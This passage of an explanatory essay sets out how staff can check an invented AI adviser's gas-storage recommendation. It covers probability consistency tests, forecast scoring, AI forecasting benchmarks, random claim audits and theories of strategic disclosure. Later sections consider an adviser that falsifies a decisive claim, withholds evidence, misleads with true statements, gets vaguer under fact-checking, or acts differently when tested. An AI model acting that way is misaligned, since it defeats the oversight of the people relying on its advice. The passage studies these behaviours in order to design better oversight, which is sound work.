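The staff should first redo the arithmetic. Suppose the adviser got its 6 billion in avoided losses by assuming that a cut would leave the country 10 billion cubic metres short, and that replacing each billion cubic metres would cost 0.6 billion more than the supplier charges. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the gas case.) The multiplication is right, so any mistake is in the inputs. The adviser may have confused a price per unit of energy with a price per unit of volume, or counted a full year's shortfall when the storage covers one winter.

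The staff can also work out how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. At a 55% chance of a cut, storage pays only if it saves more than 2/0.55, or about 3.6 billion. The purchase still pays if the extra cost is 0.4 billion instead of 0.6, but not if it is 0.3 billion.

The 20% base rate had no source in the table, so the staff should ask for the list of disputes behind it. Suppose the adviser lists 25 disputes, five of which ended in a cut. The staff check that each dispute belongs on the list and that the adviser counted cuts over three years, the same period as the forecast. Then they try other reasonable lists. If 12 of the disputes involved a pipeline through a third country, and four of those ended in a cut, using only those 12 gives a base rate of 33%.

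Even a perfect list of 25 disputes is too short to give a precise rate. Five cuts in 25 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 41% (a 95% confidence interval). The prime minister can tell from the base rate that 55% is unusually high and needs good reasons behind it, but can't decide on the purchase from the base rate alone, because the range includes the one-third threshold.

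### Whether related probabilities agree

The staff can find some errors without outside information by checking whether the adviser's numbers contradict each other. They can ask related questions in separate conversations and check whether the answers are consistent with the rules of probability.

| Rule | Invented answers | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Cut within three years 55%, no cut 60% | They add up to 115% |
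| A narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one | Cut within one year 60%, within three years 55% | The three-year figure includes the first year |
| Rival outcomes add up to 100% | Parliament rejects 60%, accepts 45%, postpones 25% | They add up to 130% |
| An overall chance is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is | 55% if the contract report is true, 20% if it is false, report 80% likely, overall chance 55% | The overall chance should be 48% |

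Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for cases where nobody can tell whether a model is right. They asked two OpenAI models 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They called a contradiction strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question and its opposite, this means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-4's answers were strongly contradictory for 11% of opposites. It failed 59% of the time on a harder check, which compared the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A.

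An adviser can fail these tests and still have better judgment than the people who criticize it. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. They rotated and mirrored positions without pawns, which doesn't change who should win, and in 6% of cases the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. A contradiction proves that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but it doesn't prove which one, or that a person would have done better.

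Passing doesn't prove much either. An adviser that answers 50% to everything will satisfy several of the rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, make this point, and looked for checks that do go with accuracy. They measured a contradiction by the profit that someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives both parties a 60% chance of winning an election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each that pays a dollar if that party wins. A trader who sells it both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. (Their actual measure uses a more elaborate kind of market, but the idea is the same.)

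Among the forecasters tested, more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, though this depended heavily on the check. One check compared the chance of "P and Q" with the chance of P times the chance of Q given P. For this check, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check that the chances of P and not P add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so the easiest check to run may reveal little about accuracy. Part of the correlation also arises because better models are better at both tasks. And because it compares whole forecasters, it can't show whether a particular estimate of 55% is right.

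Newer models do well on simple consistency checks. Most of the models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) got excellent scores for making the probabilities of rival outcomes add up and giving narrower outcomes lower probabilities. Inconsistencies arise when related questions go to separate runs or separate parts of a system. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different components of an AI agent each estimated the probability of one of four rival outcomes for the US unemployment rate in June 2026, and the estimates added up to 154%. An adviser that splits its research among several agents could easily make the same mistake.

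A contradiction between forecasts is a reason to check the reasoning behind them. Adjusting the numbers until they agree does little to improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its contradictions automatically, but it didn't become reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the answers together. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the error score fell by 9.3%. When they withheld the reasoning, the error score fell by only 2.7%. An untrained model told to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the forecasts slightly worse.

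So if the adviser's overall 55% should have been 48%, the staff should ask for the reasons behind all four numbers instead of just writing in 48%. The adviser may have been wrong about the contract report or about what happens without it.

### Recording a forecast before the decision

The vote in parliament will test the adviser only if the staff write down its forecast beforehand. "Parliament will probably resist the new terms" is too vague to use, because almost any result could be said to fit it. A usable record would be "60% that parliament votes to reject the supplier's terms by 30 September, according to the official record of proceedings." It should also include the date, the model version, and how the forecast will be scored if parliament amends the terms or never votes.

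This is harder than it looks. Metaculus, a website that specialises in forecasting questions, annulled 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

Before the prime minister decides on the storage, the staff should record all of the adviser's interim forecasts together, along with a rival's answers to the same questions, partly so that nobody can drop the awkward forecasts afterwards. Asking the adviser to "predict" events that have already happened is quicker but much less reliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that people often don't know exactly what a model's training data contained, so the model may have learned the result in training.

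### How to score it

The usual measure is the *Brier score*. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *Y*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 60% to a rejection scores 0.16 if parliament rejects the terms and 0.36 if it accepts them. The staff average the scores over many forecasts. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

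The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real belief. Suppose she thinks the chance is *q* but states *p*. Her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what she says, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. If she believes 60% and says 60%, her expected score is 0.24, but if she says 90% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.33.

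Scoring a forecast by its plain distance from the result rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely would expect a distance of 0.48 by saying 60%, but only 0.40 by saying 100%. Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the forecaster wants something other than a good average score. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a bold guess may be the better bet. An AI adviser may not care about its score at all, but the staff still need a measure that doesn't favour overstatement.

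A good Brier score depends on both *calibration* and *discrimination*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives 60% happen about 60% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The table compares three invented forecasters on the same 100 events, half of which happen.

| Forecasts (invented) | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
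|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | Good | None | 0.25 |
| 80% for fifty events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 happen | Good | Fair | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% for the same two groups | Overconfident | Fair | 0.18 |

The overconfident forecaster's estimates are the easiest to correct. She can tell likely events from unlikely ones, so a reader who knows she is overconfident can move her estimates towards 50%. No similar correction would improve the first forecaster's estimates, even though she is perfectly calibrated.

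### What one vote can show

Suppose the adviser puts the chance that parliament will reject the terms at 60%, and a rival analyst puts it at 50%. If parliament rejects them, that result was 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely on the adviser's forecast as on the rival's. A prime minister who had thought the two equally good should now favour the adviser by about 55 to 45. If parliament accepts the terms, the result favours the rival by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 to 1.

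Such evidence builds up slowly. If the two disagreed by this much on every vote, and the adviser's 60% was the correct probability each time, it would take about 114 votes for the evidence to reach 10 to 1 on average. The staff can speed this up by looking for questions on which the two disagree sharply. If the adviser says 80% and the rival 40%, a yes favours the adviser by 2 to 1 and a no favours the rival by 3 to 1. But the question should also relate to why only one of them expects a supply cut, or it will test some other skill.

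Counting hits takes just as long. A forecast is a hit if the outcome the adviser thought more likely is the one that happened. To tell an adviser with a true hit rate of 70% from one with 55%, the staff need about 65 independent forecasts. With that many, a 55% adviser has a 5% chance of passing as better than it is, and a 70% adviser has an 80% chance of passing. To compare two advisers on separate sets of questions, the staff would need about 128 forecasts from each. No gas dispute produces that many, so most of the questions would have to come from elsewhere, such as other countries' disputes, energy prices and other votes.

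The vote is much more useful as evidence about the dispute itself. Suppose the contract report is true, and the chance of a cut is 55% if parliament rejects the terms and 30% if it accepts them. With a 60% chance of rejection, the overall chance of a cut is 45%, and buying storage now gains 0.7 billion on average. If the prime minister waits and buys only after a rejection, she gains an average of 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 billion. Waiting therefore gains 80 million more than buying now, minus whatever the delay costs.

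That sum depends on the adviser's *conditional forecasts*, its estimates of what happens if parliament votes one way or the other. AI may be worse at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, tested AIs about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

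### Easy questions and questions that stand or fall together

A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. In the Metaculus tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no, so a program that always answered no would have had a hit rate close to the 70% that took 65 forecasts to establish. The staff should compare the adviser with other forecasters on the same questions, and with a crude rule such as "nothing will change."

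People often fail to beat such rules. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, on the 38 questions that have now resolved, individual participants did no better than a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change program and none that it beat the trend program.

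Correlated questions cause a different problem, because one piece of luck can decide several of them. If the staff ask about five votes in the same parliament, a single change of government could swing all five. If 65 forecasts come in 13 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they contain about as much information as 22 independent forecasts. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason. The staff could instead pick one question from each group.

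### How good AI forecasters are now

If the adviser can't build up a long record on gas disputes, the prime minister might look at how well AI systems forecast in general. These systems have improved quickly. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten leading AI forecasters with ten of its professional human forecasters on 99 questions. Its score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so the 1.2 to 1 result in parliament would score 18 points. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, down from about 20 a year earlier and too small a margin to rule out luck.

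The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI. An AI came third in spring 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it on 5 September, and that others came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The article cautions that the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world, and that the questions cover only four months.

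FRI also runs ForecastBench, a test with a changing set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FRI announced that the best AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, meaning that it couldn't distinguish them statistically. Tim Harford's column in Al Bayan gives the scores, on an index where higher is better, as 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI. The general public scored 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored a little over 61. But Lightning Rod, a company with its own AI forecaster in the rankings, notes that ForecastBench last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions.

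The evidence is now good enough that the prime minister should take a short-term forecast from a leading specialised system about as seriously as one from a skilled person. That evidence doesn't necessarily apply to her own AI adviser. A general chatbot that writes a fluent memo may forecast more like the ordinary models on that list, so her staff should find out which kind of system they are using.

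### From months to years

The supply cut could come at any time in the next three years, and the storage would last for decades. A forecasting record on questions that resolve in four months is useful here only if the same skill applies over longer periods.

Some evidence suggests that it does, at least up to about a year. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Everyone's forecasts got worse the further ahead the events were, but the superforecasters kept their advantage.

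The results of FRI's tournament are less encouraging. Participants had also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and the institute compared those estimates with accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate short-run forecasters were spread across the whole range of long-run opinion, so a leader who picked out the most accurate ones would still find them disagreeing about the risks by 2100. Nobody yet knows which of those long-run estimates are right, so the result doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless over the long run.

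The resolved questions also show that forecasters with strong general records can do poorly in a field that is changing fast. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The four errors may reflect one shared mistake. Still, people who usually do well by assuming that the future will resemble the past had trouble when it didn't, and they would have the same difficulty with a supplier that is about to do something unprecedented.

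There is hardly any long-run evidence for AI forecasting. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have the edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but people made those forecasts. In the gas case, a good score on 65 short questions should raise the prime minister's trust in the adviser's forecast of the vote a good deal, and her trust in the three-year estimate much less.

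### When the advice changes the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they describe. If the government publishes the adviser's estimate of a 60% chance of rejection, members of parliament may harden their positions or back down. Ministers may also lobby for the result they have planned around, and the adviser then gets credit for predicting an outcome that the ministers brought about.

The storage decision has the same problem more severely, because full tanks may deter a cut. Suppose the chance of a cut is 55% without storage and 25% with it, and the government buys whenever the adviser's forecast is above one third. If the adviser says 55%, the government buys, and the true chance becomes 25%. If the adviser says 25%, the government doesn't buy, and the true chance is 55%. Either forecast is wrong once the government acts on it. Fluri and colleagues describe the general problem as a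 search for *fixed points*, predictions that are still accurate after people have reacted to them. A problem can have several fixed points or, as in this example, none.

The adviser should therefore give two forecasts, one for each choice, and the staff should record both, though they can only score the one for the choice the government makes. They also have to word the question carefully. The prime minister needs to know how buying storage would change the chance of a cut, with everything else as it is now. "How likely is a cut if we buy?" may get a high answer simply because governments tend to buy storage when a cut already looks likely. Because nobody can rerun a real dispute, FRI is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

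The adviser is easier to score on events that the government can't influence. The staff might ask how likely the same supplier is to cut off a different customer this winter, or to miss its own revenue target. These outcomes won't depend on whether the prime minister took the advice, although the forecasts won't settle whether to buy the storage.

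## Checking a random sample of claims

Forecasts can take months to score, but the staff can find out within days how often the adviser's statements of fact are wrong. Suppose the full report behind the gas recommendation, which is invented like the rest of the case, contains 200 checkable claims. Checking them all would take weeks, and checking only the most important premises would leave the others untested. A *spot-check*, or check of a random sample, estimates the error rate of all 200, including claims that nobody thought important.

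### Drawing the sample

The order of the steps matters, because a sample means little if anyone could have adjusted the report or the rules to suit it.

1. The staff save the final report, so that nobody can change a claim once the checking starts.
2. They number every checkable claim from 1 to 200. They also write down how many claims they will draw, what will count as an error, and which errors will count as serious.
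3. Only then do they draw 30 numbers at random.
4. The checkers work blind. They see each claim and its source, but not the adviser's reasoning or how much the decision depends on the claim.
5. The staff grade each error. A misdated cable is a slip, while a contract that doesn't exist is serious.
6. They calculate how high the error rate of the whole report could plausibly be.

Election auditors follow much the same order. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a check of two local contests in Merced County, California. Software readings of all 7,120 ballots were posted online before the audit, so anyone could confirm that they didn't change later. Four people then supplied two digits each to start a random number generator. One honest participant is enough to stop the others from rigging such a draw.

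The staff could use dice in the same way to choose the 30 claims. They shouldn't leave the choice to the adviser or choose by eye, because people tend to pick claims that are striking or easy to look up. They should also draw single claims from the whole report instead of checking a few complete pages, since errors on one page may share a cause. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 single ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 precincts.

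### What 30 correct claims show

Suppose all 30 claims are correct. If a share *p* of the report's claims were wrong, the chance of drawing *n* correct ones would be about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes it from the statistician Hanley's 1983 article "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" For 30 claims the rule gives 10%, so as many as 20 of the 200 claims could be wrong. An exact calculation for a 200-claim report lowers that limit to 17.

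If one of the 30 claims is wrong, the upper bound rises to about 15%, and if two are wrong, to about 20%. The staff can calculate a separate bound for each grade of error. If they find two slips and no serious errors, they could report a bound of 20% for errors of any kind and 10% for serious ones.

The 10% is a pessimistic limit, so it's a poor estimate for later calculations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be cautious may backfire. Suppose the case for storage needs ten independent premises, and the chance of a supply cut falls from 55% to 20% if any of them is false. If each premise has a 10% chance of being false, the overall chance of a cut is 32%, just too low to justify buying. But if every error rate seemed equally likely before the spot-check, the best single estimate afterwards is about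 3%. The chance of a cut is then 46%, and buying is clearly worthwhile. A prime minister who used the 10% figure could decide not to buy and leave the country without gas. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything known beforehand, which here would include the adviser's error rate in earlier reports.

The bound also assumes that the checkers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a study reports none. If the checkers catch only half of the false claims, 30 clean checks give a bound of about 20%. The staff can estimate the catch rate by mixing in claims they have altered to make them false.

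Even perfect checkers will probably miss a single fatal error. If one of the 200 claims is fatally wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 15% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the staff would have to check 190 claims. A clean spot-check is therefore good evidence that the adviser isn't careless, but it does little to rule out a single error that would reverse the decision.

The staff can combine samples from several reports. If they check 30 claims in each of 20 reports and find no errors, the bound falls to 3/600, or 0.5%. But most of the reports could still contain a false claim. If 18 of the 20 contained one each, all the samples would be clean about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸).

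The combined figure also holds only if the adviser and its tasks stay the same. A new version of a model can be less reliable than the old one, as Onweller and colleagues found with citations, so one version's record is weak evidence about the next. Nineteen clean reports on routine trade statistics would also be weak evidence about a twentieth on a secret contract.

### Giving important claims a better chance

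Equal sampling gives the date of a cable the same weight as the existence of a contract. Auditors avoid this by first deciding which errors would matter. Under GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers US federal accounts, they set a level of *materiality*, the size at which an error would matter to readers, and allocate part of it to each area of the accounts.

The staff can use such a judgment to divide the claims into groups, or *strata*, and sample each at a different rate. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims could change the decision. The staff could check all 20 and spend their other ten checks on the remaining 180. If those ten checks found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate among the 180 would still be roughly a quarter. An important claim mistakenly placed among the 180 would probably never be checked.

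*Monetary-unit sampling* varies each invoice's chance of selection more finely, according to its dollar value. Auditors draw individual dollars instead of invoices, then check the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $40 invoice counts as 40 units. Dummies' *How Does Monetary Unit Sampling Work?* (2016) gives the example of $300,000 in unpaid customer invoices and a sample of 96. If the auditors take every 3,125th dollar, they are certain to include every invoice of $3,125 or more.

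The staff can weight each claim by how much the government would lose if it bought storage and the claim were false. Suppose the weights of all 200 claims add up to 10 billion, and the staff make 30 weighted draws in which the same claim can come up more than once.

| Claim (invented) | Loss if false, in billions | Chance of a check, equal sampling | Chance of a check, weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
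| Builders can finish the storage in time | 2.0 | 15% | Over 99% |
| The supplier has reopened the contract | 0.8 | 15% | 92% |
| Replacement gas would cost the stated price | 0.35 | 15% | 66% |
| Gas stocks stand at the stated level | 0 | 15% | 0% |

If checking finds no false claims in the weighted sample, the 10% bound applies to the weight, so at most about 1 billion of the 10 billion rests on false claims.

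The last row shows a weakness that the method also has in accounting. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, explains that the method works best when few items are wrong, none has a value of zero, and overstatements are more likely than understatements. An invoice recorded at far less than its true value has few dollars that could be drawn in the sample, so auditors will probably miss it. A claim whose importance the adviser has played down is just as easy to miss. The staff should give every claim some minimum weight and, where possible, have someone other than the adviser set the weights.

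### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

Election auditors also decide beforehand when they may stop checking ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count if the reported winner lost. The overall chance that the final result is wrong also depends on how likely the first count was to be wrong.

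The number of ballots to check depends mainly on how close the contest was. With a 10% risk limit, one method that Lindeman and Stark describe needs about 120 ballots on average if the winner has 60% of the vote, but 3,860 if she has 52%. In Merced County, auditors used a different method that compared paper ballots with the software's readings, and they stopped after 198 of the 7,120 ballots because all of them matched.

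No similar shortcut exists for a recommendation. Each ballot adds one vote, so a few mistakes can't overturn a wide lead, but one false claim about a contract can reverse the case for storage. A full hand count also reveals who won, but even if the prime minister had all 200 claims checked, the step from the premises to the 55% would remain unchecked.

She can borrow the practice of setting a rule in advance. Her staff might agree to draw 30 claims, stop if none is seriously wrong, and otherwise check all 200. If 20 of the 200 were seriously wrong, they would stop too early only about 3% of the time. Without a rule, they might dismiss one bad result as unlucky and draw another 30, which would raise the chance of stopping too early to about 6%.

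The records used for checking also have to be reliable. Lindeman and Stark warn that if officials can't show that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit may be "mere theater". If the energy ministry's files are wrong, 30 claims that match those files could all be false.

### When the adviser chooses where to mislead

If the staff draw the sample after the report is final, even a dishonest adviser can't bias the estimated error rate, because it can't know which claims they will check. But it can choose where to put a false claim. A careless adviser's errors are scattered through the report, and many won't affect the decision. An adviser that wants the storage built needs to falsify only one claim that the decision depends on, and a sample that gives every claim the same chance of being checked will miss it 85% of the time.

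Checking can still deter the lie. Game theorists study this kind of problem as an *inspection game*, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other whether to check. Let *q* be the chance of a check, *g* what the adviser gains from a lie that nobody catches, and *L* what it loses if caught. Lying doesn't pay if

*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

At a 15% chance of a check, the loss must be at least 5.7 times the gain.

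If the prime minister decides each time whether a check is worthwhile, the adviser will still lie sometimes. If the adviser never lied, checking would be a waste, so she would stop, and lying would become worthwhile again. The adviser ends up lying just often enough for checks to cover their cost. If a check costs 8 million and catching a lie saves 800 million, that is 1% of the time. A heavier penalty for lying doesn't lower this rate, because the prime minister responds by checking less often. She can do better by committing to a fixed rate of random checks, even when they seem unnecessary.

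It is less clear what counts as a penalty for an AI. The government can cancel the contract, but that punishes the company that made the model. The company might then train the model to stop lying, but if the training penalises only the lies people catch, the model could learn to lie in claims they don't check.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who risks nothing worse than a refusal. One example is a consultant who wants a project to go ahead whatever the facts. The speaker knows both facts that the decision depends on, but the listener can check only one of them.

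Suppose buying storage makes sense only if the supplier has reopened the contract and the builders can finish in time. The prime minister tosses a coin to decide which claim to check, and buys unless the check contradicts the adviser. If only one claim is false, she misses it and buys half the time. If she always checks the contract instead, she will never catch a lie about building time.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule avoids this problem. They compare the case where both claims are true with the two cases where only one is. An adviser with only one true claim can say whatever would persuade the prime minister if both were true, and hope that she checks the true one. Her chances of deciding wrongly in the three cases therefore add up to at least 1. If the cases are equally likely, she will be wrong at least a third of the time. Under the best rule, she will be wrong at most a third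 of the time, and following that rule never takes anything more complicated than tossing a fair coin.

Random checking isn't always the best rule, though. In another of their examples, two facts each have a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener should agree if the scores add up to at least 1. Checking one of the speaker's reported scores at random leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time, no better than ignoring the speaker. Under the best rule, the speaker must prove that at least one score is two thirds or higher, and the listener decides wrongly only a sixth of the time. When separate lines of evidence add up like this, the prime minister may do better to let the adviser pick its strongest one and then test it thoroughly.

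### When checking one claim can reveal everything

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, get a much more hopeful result for a speaker who wants to make the best possible impression, not just get a yes. For example, a firm wants to know how skilled a job candidate is at mathematics and at coding, but can test only one. The candidate wants the firm to think his total skill is high. The firm asks him what share of the total is mathematics, then gives him the mathematics test with that probability.

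Suppose his true scores are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.3 in coding. If he truthfully says that mathematics is two thirds of his total, the firm can work out both scores from either test. A score of 0.6 in mathematics implies 0.3 in coding, and vice versa, so the firm always learns that his total is 0.9.

If he claims that the two skills are equal, each test is equally likely. The firm thinks his total is 1.2 after the mathematics test and 0.6 after the coding test, so the average is still 0.9. Any other lie gives the same average, so he gains nothing on average by lying, and honesty is strictly better if he dislikes risk.

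The result extends to many cases where the speaker gains less from one strength when he already has the other. It fails when each strength is valuable only in combination with the other, for example when the total value equals the lower of the two scores. A candidate who is good at only one skill would then gain so much by claiming both that the firm would have to test the other skill every time to deter him. The firm can't test mathematics every time to deter candidates who are good only at coding and also test coding every time to deter those who are good only at mathematics.

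The storage decision is of this second kind, because a reopened contract is no reason to buy storage that will be finished too late. Most strategic recommendations probably contain some premises that are needed together like this. Random checks can do more to keep an adviser honest when it has several separate lines of evidence for the same point.

AI advice fits the other assumptions poorly too. The main model assumes that the speaker knows the truth about every item, that a check reveals it perfectly, and that the listener knows what the speaker wants. But an AI may be mistaken about the contract, and the staff may be unable to establish the truth by checking. Perhaps nobody knows what the AI is aiming at, or whether it has a stable aim. Carroll and Egorov also assume that every item can be checked, but the staff cannot check how the AI weighs the premises.

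An adviser may also respond to checking by being less specific. In the model in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a speaker gives the public coarser information when fact-checking is easier. Theory predicts a different result for a single listener, so this one may not apply to a prime minister reading alone. But her staff can easily watch for the problem by counting the checkable claims in each report. If "the supplier has reopened the contract" becomes "relations with the supplier are under strain", the error rate may fall because the adviser is being less specific.

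AI models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An adviser that gives perfect answers in a trial run might be less careful in real work. The staff should therefore sample reports that ministers use, and draw the sample of claims after the adviser has finished, so that nothing in its instructions shows which reports they will check.

### Why a few checks can certify a proof

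Mathematical proofs are one case where a few random checks can expose a single fatal error. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that a proof written out in full formal detail can be converted into a *probabilistically checkable proof*, which a checker tests by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. The number of symbols doesn't grow with the length of the proof. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time, so ten independent rounds would accept it less than once in a thousand.

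This works because the encoding spreads every error widely. Suppose two lists of 200 numbers differ in one place. Comparing one randomly chosen entry finds the difference only 0.5% of the time. But each list can also serve as the coefficients of a polynomial,

*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₁₉₉*x*¹⁹⁹.

Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 199 values of *x*, so changing one number in the list changes almost every value of the polynomial. If the checker picks *x* at random from a million values (using arithmetic that wraps around at a slightly larger prime number), the two results will differ at least 99.98% of the time.

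One false sentence in an ordinary report doesn't make the others false. The adviser can invent the transit contract and still get the stock level, the gas price and the date of the vote right, so 30 checks of other claims won't reveal the invention. The staff can't solve this by encoding the report, because encoding requires exact rules for what follows from what, and no such rules lead from a reopened contract to a 55% chance of a cut. Even where the rules exist, as in the adviser's arithmetic, encoding can only show that a result follows from its inputs. It can't show whether the official in the transit country was right about the contract.

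## Looking for evidence the recommendation leaves out

Staff who check a random sample of the adviser's claims won't find evidence the adviser left out. Suppose every premise in the invented gas recommendation is true, but the adviser never mentions that in April the supplier signed a loan agreement obliging it to maintain its gas revenue. If a supplier is three times as likely to sign such an agreement when it isn't planning a cut as when it is, learning of the agreement lowers the chance of a cut from 55% to 29%. Storage is worth buying only if that chance is above one third, so a prime minister could confirm every claim in the adviser's report and still be wrong to buy it.

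### What a reader can infer from silence

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose it, and a sceptical customer will wonder what he could have shown her instead.

In the simplest theory of disclosure, an adviser can keep quiet but can't lie, perhaps because readers will check whatever it states. Suppose the energy ministry has given the adviser a rating of the supplier's threat on a scale of 1 to 10, with every rating equally likely. An adviser that wants the storage built would show a 10. If it kept quiet about every lower rating, the prime minister would take silence to mean a rating from 1 to 9, or 5 on average, so an adviser with a 9 would do better to show it. Silence would then mean 1 to 8, and an adviser with an 8 would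 show that too. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating in turn, so the prime minister can treat silence as a 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as *unravelling*, in 1981.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker can get all the relevant information from a single self-interested adviser, but only if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows the subject well and knows what the adviser wants. If the prime minister can't tell which option an AI favours, she doesn't know which information it is likely to withhold.

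She may not even know whether the adviser has a rating. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, the adviser can keep quiet about any rating from 1 to 4. When it says nothing, she should estimate about 4.6, even if the ministry rated the threat 1. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses situations where the reader is unsure what the speaker knows, and finds that unravelling no longer works.

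An adviser that found the loan agreement and didn't mention it would write the same report as one that never looked for it. The staff can tell the two apart if the search program records every search the adviser runs and every file it opens. This record should be more reliable than the adviser's own account of its reasoning, because the program can make it without the adviser's input.

People often fail to draw the right inference from silence, even in simple cases. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game like the one with the ratings. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest, and on average they accurately predicted how receivers would respond. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A prime minister may decide on gas storage only once in her career, so she won't get that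 feedback.

### Misleading with true statements

An adviser can also mislead with a true statement, which is called *paltering*. Suppose the prime minister asks whether the supplier could afford to stop selling gas, and the adviser replies that the supplier's cash reserves reached a record in May. That is true, but the money came from the April loan, and stopping sales would breach the loan's terms. A staff member who looks up the reserves will mark the claim as confirmed.

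*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering, or using true statements to mislead, from lying by omission, in which someone passively leaves out relevant information. In two pilot studies and six experiments, the researchers found that paltering is common in negotiations. A 2014 version of the paper reported that it can help negotiators get more out of a deal. Time quotes Rogers as saying that it "doesn't feel as unethical as lying". An AI trained only to avoid false statements might learn to palter too, because the training wouldn't penalise true statements that mislead.

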